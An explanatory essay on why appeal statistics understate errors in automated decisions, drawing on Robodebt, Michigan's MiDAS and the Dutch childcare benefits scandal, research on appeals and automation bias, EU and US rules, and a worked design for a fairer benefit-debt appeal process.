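Appeals don't give a good estimate of the error rate because the people who appeal aren't like a random sample of everyone who received a decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports that US state governments using algorithms failed to tell people about a decision, explain it properly or say how to appeal. It also cites a survey of 519 social media users, in which many of the 230 who appealed had trouble with the process, often because nobody had told them how to start. Such obstacles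 are worst for people with little time, money or legal knowledge, however strong their cases.

Organised groups can push the rate in the other direction by choosing clear cases. The three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed that year about posts platforms had left up. The centre disagreed with the platform in 68% of the groups' cases, and in 84% of those from the Slovak group digiQ. This suggests that digiQ is good at finding hate speech that platforms have missed, but it doesn't show how often platforms miss it.

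To measure the error rate, someone has to re-examine a random sample that includes decisions nobody challenged. The inspector general of the US health department did this for refusals by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. The reviewers concluded that 13% of the refused requests for prior authorization met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that went to appeal that year.

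The sample contained only 250 refusals, so the 13% is imprecise, but it is a much better estimate of the error rate than the 80%. An error rate of 13% would still mean about half a million wrongful refusals a year at 2024 volumes.

### Robodebt: a yearly income divided by 26

An inquiry can find out why wrong decisions continued, because it can demand documents and question officials. The Australian government produced more than 958,000 documents for the royal commission on Robodebt, which heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But governments hold such inquiries after disasters, not after an agency loses a few appeals and fixes its software. The three cases that follow can therefore show how appeals fail, but not how often.

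Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits dating back to 2010. It began as a pilot in 2015, and by late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only their income over a longer period. The welfare department's software divided that income evenly across the fortnights.

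Suppose a woman earns 2,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. Her income for the year is 13 × 2,600, or 33,800. The software divides this by 26 and treats her as earning 1,300 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no job.

Suppose her benefits are $550 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100. On earnings of $1,300 she would lose $600, more than the whole payment. The software therefore calculates that she must repay all 13 payments, a total of $7,150, although she owes nothing.

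Income averaging gives the right answer for someone whose earnings never change. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, found that almost nobody with earnings fitted that description, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. He explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful.

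People who received a notice could correct the figures, but they might have to find payslips or bank statements from several years earlier. If they didn't reply, the department generally used the average. Some couldn't reply because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government then sent debt collectors or took people's tax refunds, as Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) describes.

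People could ask the department to review a Robodebt debt and then go to a tribunal, where many of them won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, says in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that its first level ruled against the debts 220 times and the government never appealed. An appeal would have moved the dispute from private hearings to a level whose rulings were public.

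Carney calls this gaming the system. The department ignored his own rulings, so he isn't neutral, but the royal commission largely supports him. It found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Like reading your own obituary*). Officials had some warning of the risk, since one wrote in an email that leaving such a ruling unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box" (The New Daily, *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, 2023).

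The department could also end a court challenge by cancelling the debt, which left the judge nothing to rule on. It did this with one early challenger. It also cancelled the debt of the next, Deanna Amato, but refused to pay interest on the tax refund it had taken from her, so her case continued. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful, and it stopped raising debts from averages alone. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that heavy public criticism had begun almost three years earlier.

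By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It paid most of the refunds in late 2020. A first class action led to about A$112 million in further payments in 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* says these payments were similar to interest on the money people had repaid.

The lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the royal commission had reported. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which would average A$3,800 each. People who want an individual assessment instead of a fixed payment must wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after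 the scheme began.

### MiDAS: software that decided who had committed fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported, and for almost two years it could issue a finding of fraud without human involvement.

According to the federal lawsuit that challenged it, MiDAS spread the wages an employer reported for a three-month quarter evenly across every week of that quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven would therefore seem to have hidden her earnings. MiDAS made the same mistake as Robodebt over a shorter period, but the consequences could be worse because it treated the discrepancy as possible fraud.

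MiDAS sent her a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system found her guilty of fraud by default. Many people never saw the questions, because MiDAS also searched old claims and sent messages to online accounts people had stopped using once they found work.

The agency could demand the money back with interest and add a penalty of four times the amount. A supposed overpayment of $2,000 therefore became a debt of $10,000 before interest, which the agency could take from wages and tax refunds. A person had 30 days to contest the finding. The notice said she had committed fraud but often gave no useful explanation of what she had done.

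When a judge overturned a fraud finding, the ruling affected only that finding, and the software kept producing others. The agency also had a financial reason not to examine the software closely. The fund that received its penalties and interest grew from roughly $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016.

Several claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015. The state stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone later that year, and in 2017 it agreed in a settlement to review old cases. The agency re-examined 62,784 findings of fraud and reversed about 44,000, or 70%.

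| How the agency had made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These figures are much closer to a true error rate than the Medicare Advantage figures, because the agency also reviewed findings that nobody had appealed. The table shows that a system can involve people and still be wrong almost half the time. It doesn't prove that human involvement prevented errors, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

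The agency refunded about $21 million by 2017. Victims then fought for years over whether they could also claim damages. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could, and three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million to people whose money it had seized.

### The Dutch case: when the courts agreed with the agency

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to them. From 2013 it used a model trained on earlier cases to score how likely each application was to be wrong, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

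The model accounts for only part of the scandal. It was used to select which parents to check, not to determine what they owed. Many parents came under suspicion without it, because fraud teams investigated childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of every family that used them.

If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit. For example, a parent who received €10,000 and had to contribute €1,500 herself, but could prove only €1,200, would have to repay the full €10,000 because of the missing €300. If officials decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused her an affordable repayment plan.

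Parents could file an objection with the tax authority, then appeal to a district court and finally to the Council of State, the highest court for these cases. Often nobody told them which document was missing. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

Dutch appeals failed for a different reason than Australian ones. Until October 2019 the Council of State agreed with the tax authority that the law required full repayment, so parents often lost even when the result was absurd. A low reversal rate in those years would have been evidence only that the judges and the agency applied the same rule.

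Even when parents won, little changed. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled in favour of a parent whose benefits had stopped during an investigation of a childminding agency. Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo that month saying the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents in that investigation. Her superiors didn't follow her advice. The national ombudsman also called for compensation that August, but the parents still waited years for it.

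Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, together with a few members of parliament, kept pursuing the case. The Council of State abandoned its strict reading of the law in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month.

Each parent recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000, and the state has cancelled many of these parents' debts. About 70,000 parents had applied by 2025, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000. Parents with larger losses can claim more, but many have waited years for an assessment.

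### One faulty rule, thousands of separate cases

All three agencies made people prove their innocence. Normally, a government that claims a debt would have to show that it exists. In Australia, the department used an income average instead of that evidence and left people to find their payslips. In Michigan, an unanswered questionnaire counted as proof of fraud, and in the Netherlands a missing receipt could cost a family a whole year's benefit. The agencies could have asked employers or childminders for many of the missing facts, usually more easily than someone who had changed jobs or moved house could.

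The lack of reasons added to this burden. A woman who learns that the department divided her yearly income by 26 can quickly see the mistake. If she sees only a total, she may assume that the government has better records than she does and pay a debt she doesn't owe, in which case she never appears in the appeal statistics.

A successful appeal against an automated decision can show that many other decisions are wrong too. When a tribunal finds that an average of someone's income can't prove a debt, the same reasoning applies to every debt calculated that way, whereas a caseworker's misreading of a payslip can mostly be fixed by correcting that one case. Australia's welfare department treated each such ruling as if it concerned a single caseworker's mistake. Carney counted 220 rulings, about one for every 1,700 of the 381,000 people who repaid money they didn't owe.

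The agencies had reasons to keep the cases separate. Robodebt began as a budget savings measure, and Michigan's agency collected the penalties it imposed. Shavell's argument that the threat of appeals makes officials more careful depends on reversals hurting them. Here the agency usually lost one debt when a decision was reversed, while admitting that the rule was wrong would have meant repaying everyone.

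The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes income apportionment, a second unlawful kind of averaging at the agency that ran Robodebt. Until December 2020, when someone's pay period didn't match their benefit fortnight, staff could spread the pay over two or more fortnights where the law didn't allow it. The tribunal rulings on Robodebt should have prompted the agency to check its other uses of averages, but it was still using income apportionment a year after it conceded the Amato case.

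## Experiments and rules on the design of appeals

An appeal route has to correct the disputed decision and help find other people who received the same wrong decision, which the Robodebt appeals failed to do. Most experiments on appeals measure how fair a process seems to people rather than either of these outcomes, and a process can seem fair without correcting anything.

### Feeling fairly treated

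In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) compared several kinds of appeal against a social media platform's decision with having no appeal. None of the appeals made people see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod* that the decisions were hypothetical and that nothing the participants wrote could change the outcome. The experiment therefore doesn't show that appeals are useless.

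A later experiment found that appeals did help. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose loan application had failed. The story varied in four ways: whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the software had low confidence, and whether and how Kim could contest the result.

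Explanations made participants rate the information Kim received as much fairer, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Neither the employee's involvement nor the purpose of the loan detectably affected how fair the procedure seemed. Even with an appeal, participants didn't think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's say at −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 with one that allowed new information.

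The experiment included two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and send new information, but the same software decided again. In the other, a new human reviewer decided again using only the old file. People rated the two appeals about equally fair, but each would correct different mistakes. If the file contains the wrong salary, a new reviewer will probably repeat the error, while the software might decide correctly once Kim corrects the figure. New facts may not help if the software applies a bad rule, but a new reviewer might notice the problem. A good appeal therefore needs both a new reviewer and new evidence.

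People generally want a human to review an automated decision. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues found that people choosing between review processes preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) found in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that the preference for a human reviewer was stronger among people who wanted more control over their lives. The researchers theorize that people expect a human to be easier to influence, which would explain the preference but doesn't show that humans make fewer mistakes.

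People also care which human reviews a decision. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites earlier research which found that a review seems less fair when the original decision-maker carries it out.

Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a safeguard works. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020) found that controls for a social media feed made users more satisfied whether or not the controls did anything. A company that judged its appeals process by a satisfaction survey could therefore conclude that the process worked even if the appeal button did nothing.

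Perceptions still affect how many errors get corrected, because people who expect no answer don't appeal. In the survey mentioned earlier, 245 of the 519 social media users had chosen not to appeal, and some of them thought nobody would reply (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, *Designing for Contestation*, 2021).

### What happened when appealing took more effort

Atreja and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with real appeals. It took place in 2022 on r/pics, a Reddit community of more than 29 million users whose volunteer moderators can ban people. Over four months, 880 banned users appealed. About half appealed directly to a moderator, as usual. The others first had to fill in a form about their behaviour and the community's rules, which typically took about five minutes.

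| | Usual process | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Share of submitted appeals granted | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Share of appeals seen by moderators that they granted | 11.0% | 32.1% |

The form cut the moderators' queue by 70%, and people with weak cases were more likely to give up. Only 8.7% of those who wrote abusive appeals completed the form, compared with 32.7% of the others. The reversal rate in the last row nearly tripled, although moderators granted slightly fewer appeals.

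The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the form did no harm. By a rough calculation from these figures, the form could have stopped about half of the appeals that would otherwise have succeeded. Moderators also looked for signs that users had thought about their behaviour, so they may have granted some appeals to forgive a user rather than to correct an error. The result is useful for online communities with too many appeals, but weak support for adding a form to a benefits appeal, where illness or poor reading skills may stop people with strong cases from completing it.

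### Human reviewers who follow the software

Many laws and policies are meant to make automated decisions safer by requiring a human to check them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that having a human involved can make a faulty system look acceptable.

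Even experts can follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

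But people don't always defer to algorithms. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff who screened child welfare calls in an American county, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They also had other information about the family, which probably helped. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert.

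The order in which reviewers see the evidence and the software's advice seems to matter. Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people judge fictional defendants with help from a supposed AI system (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). Wrong advice harmed people's judgements more when they saw it before forming their own. A reviewer should therefore look at the evidence before seeing the software's answer, which an agency can arrange by changing what appears on screen.

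None of these studies tested people who review appeals. A reviewer who has a claimant's objection and a payslip has more reason to disagree with the software than someone who sees only a score. No experiment seems to have put known errors into appeal files and counted how many of them reviewers caught. Agencies could do this by adding a few invented files to each reviewer's queue.

### European rights to an explanation and a review

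Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions needed for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by another law. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. When another law authorises the decision, as may happen with benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so the protection varies between laws.

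Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't require an outside reviewer. Lyons and colleagues note that guidance on the GDPR suggests that the organisation that made the decision should review it internally, but doesn't specify how.

The restriction to decisions made "solely" by software once left a gap. A bank could say that its employee had made the decision, while the credit agency said it had only supplied a score. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But Article 22 still doesn't cover applicants whose bank gives the score little weight, and they may find it hard to learn how much weight the bank gave it.

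The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data to reach the result. Providing a complicated formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see. The ruling helps people prepare a challenge to an automated decision but doesn't determine whether the challenge succeeds.

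The EU's AI Act adds two rights. Under Article 85, anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, though the authority doesn't have to change a decision about that person. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies in most of the areas listed in Annex III and covers decisions a human made with the system's help. Article 86 doesn't include a right to have the decision reviewed.

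Legislators postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, but both articles appear to have kept their original start date of 2 August 2026. The postponement also seems to cover the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so an employer or agency could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until those rules apply in December 2027.

People who work through apps, such as delivery riders, get the strongest rights. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation and a review of any decision that software made or supported, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that's impossible, pay compensation. The first review takes place inside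 the platform, and the directive doesn't cover the platform's customers.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations cover businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must tell people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached its result, and usually let people opt out. A business can refuse opt-outs if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision.

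The regulations apply only where the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. They don't apply to government agencies, so they wouldn't help someone who is told to repay benefits. A business can also avoid them by having an employee make the decision, provided that she understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the power to disagree with it. This exception is sensible if businesses follow it honestly, but an applicant can't check whether the employee met these conditions.

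Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have given people reasons for an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps a qualified right to human review.

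### Contesting a decision and getting a different one next time

Researchers also use the term "algorithmic recourse" for advice on how to get a different result from a system. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned €32,000 a year. Lyons and colleagues describe a tool that produces a "flipset", a list of changes that would flip the model's answer.

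Recourse assumes that the original decision was correct. Suppose the applicant earns €42,000, but someone swapped the digits and recorded €24,000. Advice to earn €8,000 more is useless to her because she already earns enough. She needs the lender to correct the record and decide again. An applicant who really earns €24,000 may have no grounds for an appeal, but could use the advice when deciding how much to borrow or when to reapply.

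The advice can still help someone discover an error. An applicant who earns €42,000 and reads that she needs €32,000 will suspect that the lender has the wrong figure. But she can't learn from it whether the lender was allowed to use her income in this way. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) make the general point that an explanation can show how a system reached a decision without showing whether the decision followed the applicable rules.

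Advice on recourse can also become outdated. The lender may change its model before she reapplies, and the advice may then be wrong unless the lender has promised to honour it.

### A letter about €400

An invented benefit debt shows what a better appeal route would involve. Marta receives a benefit of €700 a month, which falls by 50 cents for each euro she earns above €200. In March she earned €800 and correctly received €400. Her employer then sent the payroll record again to correct her address. The agency's software added the two records together and treated her as earning €1,600. At that income she would get no benefit, so the software generated this letter:

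> You have been overpaid €400. Pay within 28 days or we will deduct the money from your benefit.

Marta can't tell from this what went wrong. The agency could have written:

> We think we paid you €400 too much in March, but we have not made a final decision. You do not have to pay anything while you can still reply or while we review your case. Our software found two payroll records of €800 each from your employer and added them together. If you earned €1,600 in March, you were not entitled to any benefit that month. Did you earn €1,600? If not, you can tell us by 30 June by phone, by post, online or at any office. You do not have to send proof. We will check with your employer. We have enclosed both records and our calculation. Your local advice centre can help you free of charge and can reply for you.

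The new letter reaches Marta before the agency makes a decision. Lyons and colleagues describe such advance notice as best practice in Australian administrative law, which governs how government agencies treat people. After a review of disabled social media accounts, the Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* recommends that users keep access to the details of a penalty after they lose the account, and that platforms tell them whether and how AI was involved.

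The letter's reasons include the facts, the evidence for them and the rule, which is roughly what an Australian agency must provide in a statement of reasons. Marta can find the mistake in a minute because she knows her employer paid her only once. A statement that "automated data matching identified a discrepancy" would also be true, but she couldn't act on it.

The enclosed records give her access to the data. For a more complicated decision, the agency would also have to save the version of the software it used, because an updated version might give a different answer. Aler Tubella and colleagues also recommend keeping the inputs and the relevant circumstances, but acknowledge that this much record-keeping can conflict with privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep the records until the appeal deadline has passed, and longer if someone appeals.

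Marta may also need help. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. They asked about a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, to detect illegal holiday rentals. The interviewees wanted to know who was responsible, to talk to someone who could help them understand the decision, and to get support from other people in the same position. The agency should therefore name an official whom Marta can contact, and let a union or claimants' group bring one case for everyone with the same problem.

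Suspending the debt means Marta doesn't have to choose between appealing and paying rent. Suspending other decisions can be riskier. A platform that restores a scammer's account during an appeal gives him more time to find victims. Integrity Institute's *Oversight Board Public Comment* (2026) suggests considering a temporary restriction during an appeal against a permanent ban. The agency risks little by waiting to collect a €400 debt, so it should always wait.

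### After Marta replies

A reviewer who had no part in the first decision looks at the two payroll records and Marta's reply, calls the employer, and works out the correct benefit before she sees the software's figure. She has the power to cancel the debt. Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals* similarly assesses online platforms on whether at least one new human reviews each appeal and considers any information the user adds. Running the same software again wouldn't count as a review, because the software would add the two records together again.

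The agency should answer within a fixed time, such as the two weeks that the Platform Work Directive allows. If it misses the deadline, the law could cancel the debt automatically. A busy agency might then reject every appeal just before the deadline, so each rejection should include written reasons that answer the person's objection.

Besides cancelling the debt, the agency has to delete the duplicate record, or Marta may get another letter when it next checks her income. If it has already taken the €400, it should return the money with interest and pay any bank charges the deduction caused.

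If the reviewer rejects the appeal, Marta can go to an independent tribunal. In Australia, some tribunals can look at the facts again and make a new decision, while a court that checks only whether the process was lawful usually has to send the case back to the agency. Marta needs a tribunal that can make a new decision. It should publish its rulings without names, and it should be able to rule on a case that affects other people even if the agency cancels her debt to end the dispute.

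The last step is to look for similar cases. Once the reviewer confirms that the software counted a payroll record twice, the agency searches for every debt based on two records with the same employer, month and amount. Suppose it finds 3,000 debts of €400 each. It suspends them all, repairs the software and recalculates each debt. If the agency didn't search, and 10% of these people appealed and won, the other 2,700 would still lose a total of €1.08 million.

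*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's software repeatedly suspended Native Americans because it flagged surnames such as Brown Eyes as fake. Users who appealed could get their own names restored, but Facebook did not change the software until the community went to the press.

One confirmed fault in the software should be enough to trigger a search. When the cause is less clear, the agency could set a threshold in advance, such as five successful appeals in a month against the same type of decision. An outside auditor should check some of these searches, because an agency that has to repay everyone it finds has a reason to search narrowly. The auditor should also examine a random sample of debts that nobody challenged.

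### What it would cost

Suspending contested debts costs less than agencies may fear. If an agency issues 100,000 debts averaging €1,000 and people contest 20% of them, it waits for €20 million. At an interest rate of 4%, a six-week delay costs about €92,000. The full cost is higher because some people will spend the money in the meantime and be unable to repay it. But the agency can recover much of a genuine debt later, whereas a wrongful deduction may make someone miss a rent payment immediately.

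Human reviewers are more expensive. If each of the 20,000 appeals takes two hours of staff time at €50 an hour, the reviews cost €2 million. The agency can reduce this cost by fixing the causes of errors and by asking people simple questions before it issues a debt. Marta's case might take five minutes if she could answer the letter by phone.

Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that organisations may find it cheaper to check only the decisions that people contest, and pay penalties for any that broke the rules. This is probably true, but people who receive wrong decisions and never appeal are harmed as a result.

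### People who abuse the process

Some people will appeal only to delay a payment they owe. A short deadline limits what they can gain, and the agency can charge ordinary interest on debts that turn out to be correct. A fee or a long form would deter more of them, but it would also deter people in Marta's position.

Agencies also worry that giving detailed reasons will help fraudsters avoid detection. The concern is fair for the software that selects cases for investigation, since someone who knows that it ignores payments below €500 could split a larger payment into several small ones. The same concern is a much weaker reason to hide the evidence for a debt. The agency can keep its selection method from the public, let an auditor examine it, and still show Marta the payroll records it used to calculate what she owes.

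### Trade secrets

The Houston school district used software from a private company to evaluate teachers and sometimes to end their contracts. The company refused to release its source code or methods, which it regarded as trade secrets. As Lyons and colleagues recount, twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this violated their constitutional right to due process, because they couldn't meaningfully challenge the result.

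An appeal often doesn't require the source code. Marta needs the two payroll records, the income rule and the calculation, none of which is a trade secret. In harder cases, a tribunal or independent expert could examine the software in private, much as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling allows.

Some machine-learning systems produce scores without reasons that a person could check, even if the supplier discloses everything. An agency might still use such a system to choose which cases its staff look at, if an auditor has tested it for errors and discrimination. But the agency shouldn't treat a score as evidence that someone owes money, and it has no grounds for sending a debt letter unless staff find independent evidence of the debt.
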